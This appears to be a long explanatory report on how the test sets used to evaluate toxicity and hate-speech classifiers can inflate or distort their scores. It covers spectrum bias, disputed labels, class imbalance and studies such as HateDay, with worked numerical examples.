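Doctors face the same problem when they evaluate tests for disease. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent a test's performance if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Medical researchers came to call this spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because a test's performance really does differ between groups of people.

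Their example is a pregnancy test that researchers try out at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either well into a pregnancy or a friend or relative who is very unlikely to be pregnant. The test would seem less reliable in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect with a model much like the one above. Each person has a true value of some trait, such as blood sugar, and has the disease if that value passes a threshold. The test measures the trait with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people near the threshold. The researchers simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. When the trait followed a single bell curve, the test had a sensitivity (the medical name for recall) of 85% and a specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) of 95%. When the trait's distribution had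 two separate humps, with few people in between, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%.

They also describe an imaginary doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection. One report compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another evaluates the same test in the general population and gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. Suppose one in ten of the doctor's patients with symptoms is infected. A patient who tests positive then has a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and a 50% chance by the second's. Both calculations account for how rare the infection is, so adjusting for rarity alone doesn't remove the difference.

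Medical researchers have also measured this inflation in real studies, by comparing those that recruited patients and healthy controls separately with those that tested everyone from one clinical population. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls the patients in the first kind of study "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies in which such designs overestimated performance threefold, and it warns of the same inflation when researchers validate AI systems for reading scans this way.

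"Threefold" refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. A test that correctly classifies 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy has a ratio of (0.8/0.2)², or 16. A test with triple that ratio, 48, could correctly classify about 87% of each group. The 95% confidence interval for the tripling ran from 2.0 to 4.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

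A later analysis of 487 studies found a ratio 4.9 times as high in those that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. Those five came from two areas of medicine, and the overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for certain bacterial infections but much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

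The odds ratio of the classifier with r = 0.5 increases by similar factors. It is 4 on the whole pool, 13 on the top and bottom 20%, and 27 on the top and bottom 10%, so selection multiplies it by about 3.2 and 6.7. The comparison with the medical figures is rough, because those studies rarely picked patients by rank, but it suggests that the model's figures aren't wildly exaggerated.

The inflation doesn't always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a genetic test for tuberculosis, then left out the four that had recruited separate control groups. The five remaining studies gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and overall performance was much the same as before. With so few studies, the sensitivity could have been from 59% to 92%, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. This test may also have fewer borderline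 cases than a toxicity classifier, because the bacterium's genetic material is either in a sample or not, while toxicity has no such clear dividing line.

### Do better models still come out ahead?

In the simple model, inflated scores don't matter to a researcher who only wants to know which of two classifiers is better. Accuracy, AUC and correlation all rise with r, whatever share of the pool the test uses, so the classifiers keep their order, although the gaps between their scores change.

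| r | Accuracy on the whole pool | Accuracy on the top and bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 99.9% |

Testing on only the extremes exaggerates the differences between weak classifiers. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 7 percentage points of accuracy on the whole pool and 13 on the extremes. Among strong classifiers, the differences shrink because accuracy can't go above 100%. Raising r from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 11 points on the whole pool but only 5 on the extremes. A classifier with r = 0.9 would make only about 18 mistakes on 20,000 extreme texts. If 1% of the labels were wrong, 200 texts would be mislabeled, and the ranking of the best classifiers could depend more on those labeling errors than on the classifiers' own mistakes.

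The self-diagnosis models were mostly far from this ceiling, and the sample probably exaggerated the differences between models. GPT2-XL's 72.7% on the top and bottom 10% would correspond to about 61% on the whole pool, compared with 69% for T5, so the gap between the two would shrink from nearly 15 points to about 8.

The ranking of two classifiers can also change if they are good at different things. Suppose one is a list of offensive words and the other takes context into account. Toxicity scores partly follow swearing. Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between a prompt's toxicity score and its profanity. The word list should therefore do well on the highest-scoring texts, and also on the lowest-scoring ones, which rarely contain listed words. The middle includes sarcastic insults without swearing and friendly messages with plenty of it. The figures below are invented and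 assume a test that covers 20% of the pool.

| | Extremes (20% of pool) | Middle (80% of pool) | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 95% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier that uses context | 90% | 70% | 74% |

The word list scores 5 points higher than the other classifier on the extreme sample but 7 points lower on the whole pool. A team that used the extreme sample to choose between them would pick the worse classifier for its comments.

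It is hard to say whether leaving out the middle has changed which real toxicity classifiers rank higher, because few researchers report results for the extremes and the middle separately. Among the self-diagnosis models, GPT2-XL would overtake T5 on the whole pool if it beat T5 on the middle cases by a large enough margin. That margin would be about 4 points if the test covered a fifth of the pool, and about 29 points if it covered two thirds.

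A four-point lead would be small, but nothing in the results suggests that GPT2-XL had one. A model that is better at recognising plain insults from a description is probably better at recognising veiled ones too. The ranking of the largest T5 above the smallest GPT-2, which did no better than chance, is even more secure. If one classifier led another by two or three points on an extreme sample, that would be much weaker evidence that it was better, especially if the two work in different ways or both score above 95%.

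## Doubtful labels in the middle of the scale

In the simple model from the last section, every label is correct, but on real texts, labels near the cutoff are often doubtful. A comment with a reference score of 0.52 gets the machine label "toxic", though nearly half its readers might see nothing wrong with it. Leaving such comments out of a test therefore raises accuracy in a second way, by removing the labels people are most likely to dispute.

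### How often a calibrated score gives the right label

Suppose a reference score is perfectly calibrated to human judgement, so that a reader would call 80% of the texts scored 0.8 toxic, and 30% of those scored 0.3. The machine label at 0.8 is "toxic", so a reader disagrees with it 20% of the time. At 0.3 the label is "non-toxic", and a reader disagrees 30% of the time. In general, the probability of disagreement at score s is the smaller of s and 1 − s.

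The probability that a reader disagrees with the label rises in a straight line from 0 at s = 0 to 0.5 at s = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at s = 1. The area under this triangle is 1/2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, so if a collection's scores are spread evenly, a reader disagrees with a quarter of the labels on average. Nobody who knows only the score can predict a reader's answer more than 75% of the time, because the label is the more likely answer for every text. For texts that score below 0.1 or above 0.9, the probability of disagreement averages only 0.05.

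| Scores in the test, evenly spread | Labels that match a reader's judgement |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 75% |
| Below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 95% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 70% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 55% |

Doubtful labels lower a classifier's measured accuracy even if the classifier is equally good on every text. Suppose it matches the reader's judgement 90% of the time at every score, and its mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. It is marked correct when it and the label are both right or both wrong. On evenly spread scores, where 75% of the labels are right, its accuracy is 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 70%. On the two extremes, where 95% are right, it is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%, and the 16-point difference comes entirely from the labels.

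Few collections have toxicity scores spread as evenly as those of the full sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. Most web text scores near zero, where a calibrated label would nearly always be right.

### Two reasons for a score of 0.5

A group of texts can have a calibrated score of 0.5 for two reasons. Readers may be evenly split on each text, in which case no classifier can agree with a randomly chosen reader more than half the time. Or half the texts may be plain insults and the other half plainly harmless, but the tool that scored them can't tell them apart. A better classifier could then get every text right.

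The 75% limit therefore always applies to labels made from the score, but it applies to other classifiers only if the doubt comes from the readers. Researchers can't tell whether it does from the score alone, so they need several human judgements of the same text.

In a pilot for the survey in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, five people rated each of 800 comments, 80 from each tenth of the Perspective scale. Agreement among raters was 90% for comments scoring below 0.1, about 65% for those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.7 and 0.8, and 80% for those above 0.9. So at least part of the doubt about labels in the middle of the scale comes from disagreement among readers. The raters' combined verdict was "not toxic" in every band up to 0.7, so treating scores above 0.5 as toxic would have mislabelled the typical comment between 0.5 and 0.7.

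Labels were also less reliable at the toxic end of the scale than at the harmless end. In the main survey, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Where Perspective gave a 90% likelihood of toxicity, only half of the participants agreed. If the toxic half of an extreme sample consisted of comments like these, and people accepted every label in the non-toxic half, the labels would match people's judgements 75% of the time, the same rate as calibrated labels on evenly spread scores. The top 10,000 texts from a large pool might score well above 0.9 and have better labels, but the 95% in the table is still optimistic wherever Perspective's scores are too high.

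The doubt about labels also affects the self-diagnosis test. The largest T5 model in that test matched Perspective's labels on GPT-2's writing 87.3% of the time, averaged over six attributes, while Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective on toxicity only 80% of the time in their own small sample of such texts. The self-diagnosis test probably left out many of the texts on which people and Perspective disagree, since T5 is unlikely to have been a better judge than Gehman and colleagues.

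### Accuracy on disputed tweets

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) measured how much classifiers' performance depends on agreement among human annotators. They collected tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. To get plenty of disputed tweets, they ran five slightly different versions of a classifier over 400,000 tweets and picked equal numbers on which the versions voted five to none, four to one and three to two. Five American crowd workers then labelled each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not. The researchers mixed in tweets with known answers and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of those right.

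The workers were unanimous on 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and split three to two on 28%. Leonardelli and colleagues trained BERT on the tweets with clearer labels and tested it separately at each level of agreement. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (2025), Lu, Ma and colleagues tested twelve language models zero-shot on the same tweets. The table includes the best model, GPT-4o, and the average of the six closed models. It also includes entries to OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues rescored these entries after having workers relabel 1,173 of the competition's test tweets.

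| Classifier and measure | Unanimous | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, F1 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| 81 OffensEval entries, average F1 | 0.915 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 94% | 81% | 60% |
| Six closed models, average accuracy | 88% | 72% | 57% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on all 10,753 tweets was 80%. Dropping the tweets on which annotators split three to two would raise it to 89%, and keeping only the unanimous ones would raise it to 94%. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are a few generations old, but using a larger model didn't help much with the disputed tweets. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 8-billion version by about 6 points on unanimous tweets and 3 points on three-to-two tweets.

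Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately picked more disputed tweets than a random sample would contain. They estimate that people would be unanimous on 69% of their original pool of 400,000 tweets and split three to two on only 12%. If GPT-4o had the same accuracy at each level of agreement, it would get about 87% of that pool right. Testing it only on the unanimous tweets would still cut its apparent error rate by more than half, from 13% to 6%.

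Most OffensEval entries had an F1 above 0.90, which Leonardelli and colleagues attribute largely to a shortage of disputed tweets in the test. They found that annotators agreed unanimously on 76% of its tweets and split three to two on 10%, only slightly more agreement than they estimate for ordinary tweets. The gap is wider among offensive tweets. By their figures, annotators would agree unanimously on about 30% of those in the original pool, compared with 45% in the OffensEval sample. A test can therefore have a fairly natural share of disputed texts overall but too few in the class that moderators care about.

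### Mistakes and differences of opinion

When five annotators split three to two on a tweet, one picked at random has a 60% chance of being in the majority. GPT-4o also matched the majority on 60% of those tweets. On four-to-one tweets, the figures are 80% for an annotator and 81% for GPT-4o. The annotators have an advantage here, because their own votes help decide the majority. It seems harsh to count all of GPT-4o's minority answers as errors when a person would have given about as many. On the unanimous tweets, though, GPT-4o disagreed with all five annotators about 270 times, and most of those answers were probably mistakes.

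A new annotator also matches the majority label less often when the original annotators disagreed. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. An independent expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd workers' answers, and matched the majority on 96% of the 81 comments the workers had labelled unanimously and 72% of the 39 on which they had disagreed.

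Annotators may disagree because some were careless. Leonardelli and colleagues tested this by training BERT only on tweets that had split annotators three to two, first with the majority labels and then with random ones. F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.51, so the majority labels carried information, though they were less useful for training than labels with clearer agreement. When the researchers read the disputed tweets, they found many that needed more context, along with rhetorical questions and anger aimed at nobody in particular, such as "Amen! Enough of this crap!"

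Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for careless labelling in HateXplain, a set of posts that three workers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers also highlighted the words that decided their choice. Of the pairs who split between hateful and offensive on a post, 58% had at least half of their highlighted words in common, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. They had apparently noticed the same thing but had different thresholds for calling it hateful, although three workers per post are too few to rule out some misreading.

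*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate annotators' slips from their settled opinions. It used Jigsaw's set of 1.8 million comments, which includes about 100,000 cases of an annotator labelling the same comment more than once. If an annotator departs from their usual opinion with probability p, two of their answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For one group of closely divided comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes p about 0.18. The paper used these estimates to remove the slips, then compared classifiers with the remaining individual opinions instead of a single majority label.

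A model built to a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition had an AUC of 0.973 against the majority labels and 0.726 against individual opinions. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer scored 0.734 against individual opinions, only slightly better than the real model. Without the correction for annotators' slips, the hypothetical classifier scored 0.697. Slips therefore explain only a small part of the drop, and most of it comes from disagreement between annotators.

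The imaginary classifier answers only yes or no, so a classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object to them could get a higher AUC. Gordon and colleagues are therefore not quite right to treat the imaginary classifier's AUC as the best any classifier could achieve. The correction doesn't lower every result as much. On a task where people choose the intended meaning of a word, the imaginary classifier still had an accuracy of 99.7%.

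Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that, in political science, a model's disagreement with a human label should not automatically count against the model. They had 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same written instructions as three human coders to texts from 14 studies. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The models disagreed more, both with people and among themselves, on the texts that had divided the human coders.

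The argument is weaker for a classifier whose disagreements mostly go one way. If people are evenly divided, the classifier should err in both directions. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the models labelled more than half of the narrowly non-offensive tweets offensive. In the TikTok study, the language model Qwen3.5 disagreed with the expert on 29 of 120 comments, and in 26 of those cases Qwen3.5 labelled the comment hostile and the expert did not. According to the expert's notes, many of these 26 disagreements arose because Qwen3.5 read a reference to immigrants into a vague comment or treated criticism of immigration policy as hostility to immigrants. People might reasonably dispute the label on any one of these comments, but a moderator who used the model would remove too many of them.

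Clearer instructions can reduce the disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified one vague set of coding rules, people agreed more with one another and with the models. But Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) reports an earlier warning from Gordon that annotators given a very precise definition may suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. That matters little if the aim is to apply a platform's written policy consistently, but it is a problem if the aim is to predict which comments will upset people.

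### When training leaves out the middle too

In the master's thesis *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection* (Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam), Kim (2025) removed an intermediate class from the training data as well as the test set. People had labelled the tweets as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or clean. Kim trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on only the hateful and clean tweets. On a test set of 147 hateful and 420 clean tweets, the model was 95% accurate, and 93% of the tweets it classified as hateful had that label.

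Kim then added the 1,912 offensive tweets to the test, with "not hateful" as the correct label. The model classified about 1,553 of them as hateful. Accuracy fell to 36%, and precision for hate fell from 93% to 8%. Recall stayed at 87% because the hateful tweets and the model's predictions for them had not changed.

The collapse would be less severe on most websites, because offensive tweets made up 77% of this test set, far more than in ordinary traffic. Including offensive tweets in training helped but didn't solve the problem. A version trained on all three classes had a precision of 46% for hate and found only 43% of the hateful tweets.

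Kim also scored the first model's answers with offensive and hateful tweets combined in one "non-clean" class. This raised accuracy from 36% to 84%, although the answers were the same. About 1,550 answers were right or wrong depending on which class the offensive tweets belonged to. A test without those tweets would give 95% under either definition, so a platform couldn't use it to find out that the model was unsuited to its rules.

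The self-diagnosis models did not learn from labelled examples of toxicity in this way. Labels affected them only through the choice of a threshold, so the thesis shows what can happen when a classifier learns from extremes, but it does not estimate how well the self-diagnosis models perform on middle cases.

### One tool that both picks the texts and labels them

In the self-diagnosis test, Perspective both ranked the texts and supplied the labels. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with Perspective on the texts it scored highest and lowest, including any it mislabeled.

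Some of its errors follow a pattern. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity detectors overrate comments that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and comments in African American English. One reason is that the detectors rely too heavily on individual words, such as swearwords and slurs. A large enough error of this kind puts a harmless comment among the 10,000 highest-scoring texts, where it is labelled "toxic", while a politely worded insult can be among the lowest-scoring texts and be labelled "non-toxic".

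Suppose 1,500 of the top 10,000 texts are harmless comments of this sort, and 300 of the bottom 10,000 are polite insults. A classifier that agreed with people about every text would score 91% on this test, while a copy of Perspective would score 100%. A classifier that reacted to the same words as Perspective could also score higher than the one that agreed with people.

Those numbers are invented, but Leonardelli and colleagues' data gives an idea of how common confident errors can be. Their five classifiers unanimously called 1,925 of the labelled tweets non-offensive, and most annotators disagreed with them on 4% of these. The classifiers unanimously called another 2,097 offensive, and most annotators disagreed on 31%, including 144 tweets that all five annotators said were not offensive. The classifiers were variants of one model with overlapping training data, so they probably shared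 many errors. If a test set had used their unanimous votes as labels, nearly a third of the tweets labelled offensive would have been mislabelled.

A tool can be well calibrated overall, with the right share of toxic texts at each score, and still score identity mentions too high and veiled insults too low.

GPT-2 and T5 were not trained on Perspective's scores, so their agreement with it is still evidence that they detected something about toxic language. The test can't show how much of that agreement came from detecting abuse and how much from responding to the same words as Perspective. Human labels would help to separate the two, even if Perspective's scores were still used to choose the texts. Human labels matter more as classifiers improve, because a model that classifies identity mentions and friendly swearing better than Perspective does would lose accuracy on this test each time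 it was right and Perspective was wrong.

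## Class balance and the choice of metric

If the top texts are toxic, a sample of equal numbers from each end of the ranking is about half toxic. In ordinary text, the toxic share is usually a few percent or less. This difference affects a classifier's results separately from the omission of the middle of the ranking, and it doesn't always make them look better.

### How common toxic text is

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and reported Perspective scores for Gopher's training text and output. Only 0.8% of the training text scored above 0.5, compared with 0.4% of the text Gopher generated without a prompt.

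In the validation portion of Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites, people marked 7,671 of 97,320 comments as toxic, or 7.9%, according to *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024). Only 224 of all the comments, about one in 430, were threats.

Hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, is rarer than toxic text in general. It makes up an average of 0.7% of tweets in HateDay, a random sample described below. By contrast, *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) found that 37% of posts on 4chan's politics board scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The right prevalence for a test set therefore depends on where people will use the classifier.

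Research datasets often contain a far higher proportion of abuse than ordinary traffic because researchers search for abuse when collecting them. Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, examined seven Twitter datasets collected by keyword or hashtag, in which between 5.8% and 31.6% of the tweets were hateful.

### A pool of 100,000 comments

The figures in this example are invented. A site has sorted 100,000 comments into four ranges by reference score, and people have labelled every one. The classifier's recall differs between ranges, as does its false-positive rate, which is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags as toxic.

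| Score range | Comments | Toxic | Toxic comments caught | Non-toxic comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90,000 | 450 (0.5%) | 90 (20%) | 896 (1%) |
| Second | 7,000 | 1,400 (20%) | 560 (40%) | 840 (15%) |
| Third | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 840 (70%) | 320 (40%) |
| Highest | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 855 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
| All | 100,000 | 4,000 (4%) | 2,345 (59%) | 2,086 (2.2%) |

Suppose a researcher tests the classifier on only 500 comments from each end, and the rates in the table hold throughout each range. About 478 of the 1,000 comments are toxic. The classifier catches 428 of these and also flags 20 of the 522 non-toxic comments.

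The extreme sample has a larger share of toxic comments than the pool, and it leaves out comments in the middle of the toxicity range. To separate the effects of these two differences, the table below adds a rebalanced sample with the same toxic share as the extreme sample. Its toxic comments are randomly selected from all 4,000 in the pool, and its non-toxic comments are randomly selected from all 96,000.

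| | Whole pool | Rebalanced sample | Extreme sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic share | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 79% | 93% |
| Precision | 53% | 96% | 96% |
| Recall | 59% | 59% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

Precision rises from 53% to 96% when toxic comments become common, and removing the moderately toxic comments doesn't raise it further. Recall doesn't change with the rebalancing, and rises from 59% to 90% only when the middle is removed. Accuracy falls by 17 points with the rebalancing and regains 14 when the middle is removed, so it ends up 3 points lower on the extreme sample than on the whole pool.

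Accuracy is high on the pool because most of the comments are plainly harmless. The classifier gets nearly 99% of the lowest range right, and that range holds nine tenths of the comments. But a program that labeled every comment non-toxic would also be 96% accurate on the pool, while catching no toxic comments. On the extreme sample, its accuracy would be 52%.

In the bell-curve model, leaving out the middle raised accuracy because half of the pool was toxic. The estimates of about 70% for the largest T5 model on its whole pool depend on the same assumption. If most of GPT-2's texts were plainly harmless, T5's accuracy on all of them could have been higher than the 87.3% it scored on the extremes, even if it missed much of the toxic text. Calling a result inflated therefore makes little sense without naming the metric and the population. In the example of the site's comments, the extreme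 sample inflates precision and recall but slightly deflates accuracy.

A similar problem affects F1 when researchers calculate it over both classes together. Zhang and Luo found that most hate speech studies reported this "micro-averaged" F1, which equals accuracy when each text gets exactly one label. In one study they cite, the best F1 for sexist messages alone was 47 points lower than the overall figure.

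### Which metrics depend on prevalence

Recall depends only on the toxic texts in a test set, and the false-positive rate only on the non-toxic ones. Doubling the number of toxic texts therefore changes neither, except by chance, as long as the added texts are of the same kinds as the original ones. AUC doesn't change either, because it is based on comparing random toxic texts with random non-toxic ones, regardless of how many there are of each.

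Precision does change, because it compares the number of toxic texts flagged with the number of non-toxic texts flagged. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the formula

precision = recall / (recall + false-positive rate / r)

where r is the number of toxic texts for every non-toxic one. It is easier to use in the form of odds. The odds that a flagged text is toxic are r times the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. In the example that ratio is 0.586/0.0217, or about 27. With one toxic comment for every 24 non-toxic ones, the odds are 27/24, which is a precision of 53%.

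By this formula, precision can fall quickly as toxic texts become rarer. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) considers a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its precision would be 99.8% if half of all texts were toxic, 86% if one in 100 were, and 38% if one in 1,000 were. The paper points out that a test set needn't have the same class balance as real traffic, since researchers can calculate precision for any prevalence afterwards.

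That works only if the test set has the right mix of texts within each class, which an extreme sample doesn't have. Correcting the example's extreme sample to a prevalence of 4% gives a precision of 49%, close to the true 53%, but only because recall and the false-positive rate are both too high and the two errors nearly cancel. The correction also doesn't change recall, which is 90% in the sample but should be 59%. With machine labels, all 500 top comments would count as toxic and all 500 bottom ones as non-toxic. The false-positive rate would then be 1.1%, and the corrected precision would be 77%, further from the true value.

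Correcting the self-diagnosis result for class balance gives a low precision, even under optimistic assumptions. Suppose the largest T5 made errors at the same rate in both classes, giving it a recall of 87.3% and a false-positive rate of 12.7%, and that these rates held on ordinary text. If one text in 100 were toxic, its precision would be about 6%, with about 14 false alarms for every toxic text it found. A developer could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more toxic text.

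Average precision depends on prevalence in the same way. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) notes that a classifier that ranks texts at random has an average precision equal to the prevalence. Its AUC is 0.5 at any prevalence. The same paper simulates a task with a rare positive class in which a classifier has an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects the view that a gap between AUC and average precision shows that AUC exaggerates performance when the positive class is rare, because the two metrics measure different things. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) adds that whether a metric should vary with prevalence depends on the context, and that for comparing models it generally shouldn't. For moderators, though, average precision has the advantage of reflecting how many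 harmless comments they would have to read, provided that researchers measure it at a realistic prevalence.

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes recalculating precision as if every test set had the same prevalence. This makes results from a set that is 5% toxic and a set that is 30% toxic easier to compare. It doesn't correct for leaving out the middle cases, which also affects recall, the false-positive rate and AUC.

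In practice, prevalence and the mix of cases often change together. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that when doctors move a test from a population where a disease is common to one where it is rarer, sensitivity typically falls and specificity rises. The invented classifier shows the same pattern. Its recall falls from 90% on the extreme sample to 59% on the whole pool, while the share of non-toxic comments it clears rises from 96% to 98%.

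### Hate speech on one day of Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested hate speech classifiers on a random sample of real posts. They started with all tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, roughly 375 million. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), or 240,000 in total.

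Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. Hateful tweets ranged from 0.2% of the Kenyan sample to 1.7% of the Indian one. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones in every sample, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

The researchers tested publicly available hate speech classifiers, Perspective's identity attack score and two small language models with zero-shot prompts. They ran the same classifiers on existing academic datasets and, for six languages, on HateCheck, a set of functional tests (examples written to check how classifiers handle known difficulties).

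| Test texts | Average precision for hate speech |
|---|---|
| HateCheck functional tests | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | 40% |
| Random tweets (HateDay) | 9.4% |

Some individual results are uncertain because hateful tweets are so rare. The Kenyan sample contained only 31, and Perspective's average precision there was 9.1% (95% confidence interval: 3% to 15%). The sample also covers a single day on one platform. But random tweets gave lower scores than academic datasets for every language and country, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap.

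The choice of test set also changed which classifier looked best. On academic Spanish datasets, a classifier called RoBERTuito had an average precision of 72.6% and Perspective 50.9%. On random Spanish tweets, RoBERTuito scored 8.2% and Perspective 34.1%. A platform that relied on the academic scores would have chosen the worse tool for its Spanish tweets. Tonneau and colleagues attribute Perspective's general lead on random tweets to Jigsaw's efforts to make it work on unfamiliar text. RoBERTuito's training data may also have included some of the academic tweets.

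### How much of the gap is rarity?

The drop from 40% to 9.4% could be due entirely to hate being rarer in random tweets, rather than to the classifiers being worse at identifying it there. Suppose hate is as common in the academic datasets as in the seven that Zhang and Luo examined. If a classifier kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would fall from 40% on those datasets to between 1% and 7% at a prevalence of 0.7%. This conversion applies to precision at a single threshold, so it is only a rough guide to average precision.

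The rarity of hate speech probably explains much of the difference between countries too. Perspective's average precision was 42.9% on Indian tweets and 12.3% on American ones, but hate speech was more than three times as common in the Indian sample. By the same rough conversion, the American figure would be about 33% if hate speech were as common as in the Indian sample.

*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Nigerian Twitter, allows a better check because it reports the prevalence of hateful tweets in both of its test sets. The first set was 30,000 tweets drawn at random, of which 0.16%, or about 48, were hateful. For the second, the researchers ran ten classifiers over 100 million tweets and selected about 2,000 from those each classifier scored highest, and half of the selected tweets were hateful. The language model DeBERTaV3, after training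 on other tweets from the project, had an average precision of 85% on the high-scoring tweets and 30% on the random ones.

If each class's scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, and only the prevalence changed, average precision would have dropped from 85% to about 2%. The actual drop was much smaller, probably because the non-hateful tweets in the second set were included after a classifier flagged them as possibly hateful, whereas most random tweets are easy to recognize as non-hateful. The 2% is only approximate, since real score distributions can differ from bell curves, especially among the highest scores. But the result suggests that the random tweets were easier to classify, and that DeBERTaV3's average precision fell because hateful tweets were so rare.

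HateDay also attributes much of the low precision to offensive text. Offensive tweets often contain the same swearing as hateful ones, and they made up an average of 32.3% of the 50 top-scored tweets in each sample. Removing them would multiply precision among the top-scored tweets by 1/(1 − 0.323), or about 1.5, for example from 20% to 30%. This improvement is substantial but smaller than the gap in average precision, which was more than four times as high on the academic datasets as on random tweets.

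The two explanations overlap, because offensive text lowers precision more when hate is rare. The random Nigerian sample had ten offensive tweets for every hateful one, while the high-scoring sample had fewer than one offensive tweet for every two hateful ones. If a classifier caught half the hateful tweets and mistook 5% of the offensive ones for hate, it would make one such false alarm for every hateful tweet it caught in the random sample, but only one for every 23 in the high-scoring sample.

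A toxicity classifier should have less trouble with these tweets, since many of the offensive ones are toxic by Perspective's definition and would be correctly flagged. Toxic text is also more common than hate speech. HateDay's 9.4% is therefore probably too low an estimate for toxicity detection, though rarity lowers precision in the same way for both tasks.

### Detection at very low false-positive rates

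When nearly all texts are harmless, a useful classifier must find toxic ones while flagging very few of the others. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) measured this by setting each classifier's threshold so that it flagged only a small fixed share of harmless prompts to chatbots, then counting how many toxic prompts it caught.

One test used 5,083 prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, 362 of them toxic. LlamaGuard, a language model trained to detect unsafe prompts, was 95.5% accurate at its best threshold. Labeling every prompt harmless would have been 92.9% accurate. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, LlamaGuard caught only 19 of the toxic prompts (5.25%).

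Hu and colleagues' own method uses the probabilities a chatbot gives to possible first words of its reply, such as "Sorry". Its accuracy was 97.7%, only about two points higher than LlamaGuard's. But at the same false-positive rate, it caught 42.5% of the toxic prompts, eight times as many as LlamaGuard. If one prompt in 100 were toxic, about 81% of the prompts it flagged would be toxic, compared with 35% of those LlamaGuard flagged.

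These estimates depend on very few prompts. A false-positive rate of 0.1% allows four or five mistakes on 4,721 harmless prompts, and a rate of 0.01%, which the researchers also report, allows none. A few toxic prompts mislabelled as harmless could raise the threshold and make a good classifier look poor.

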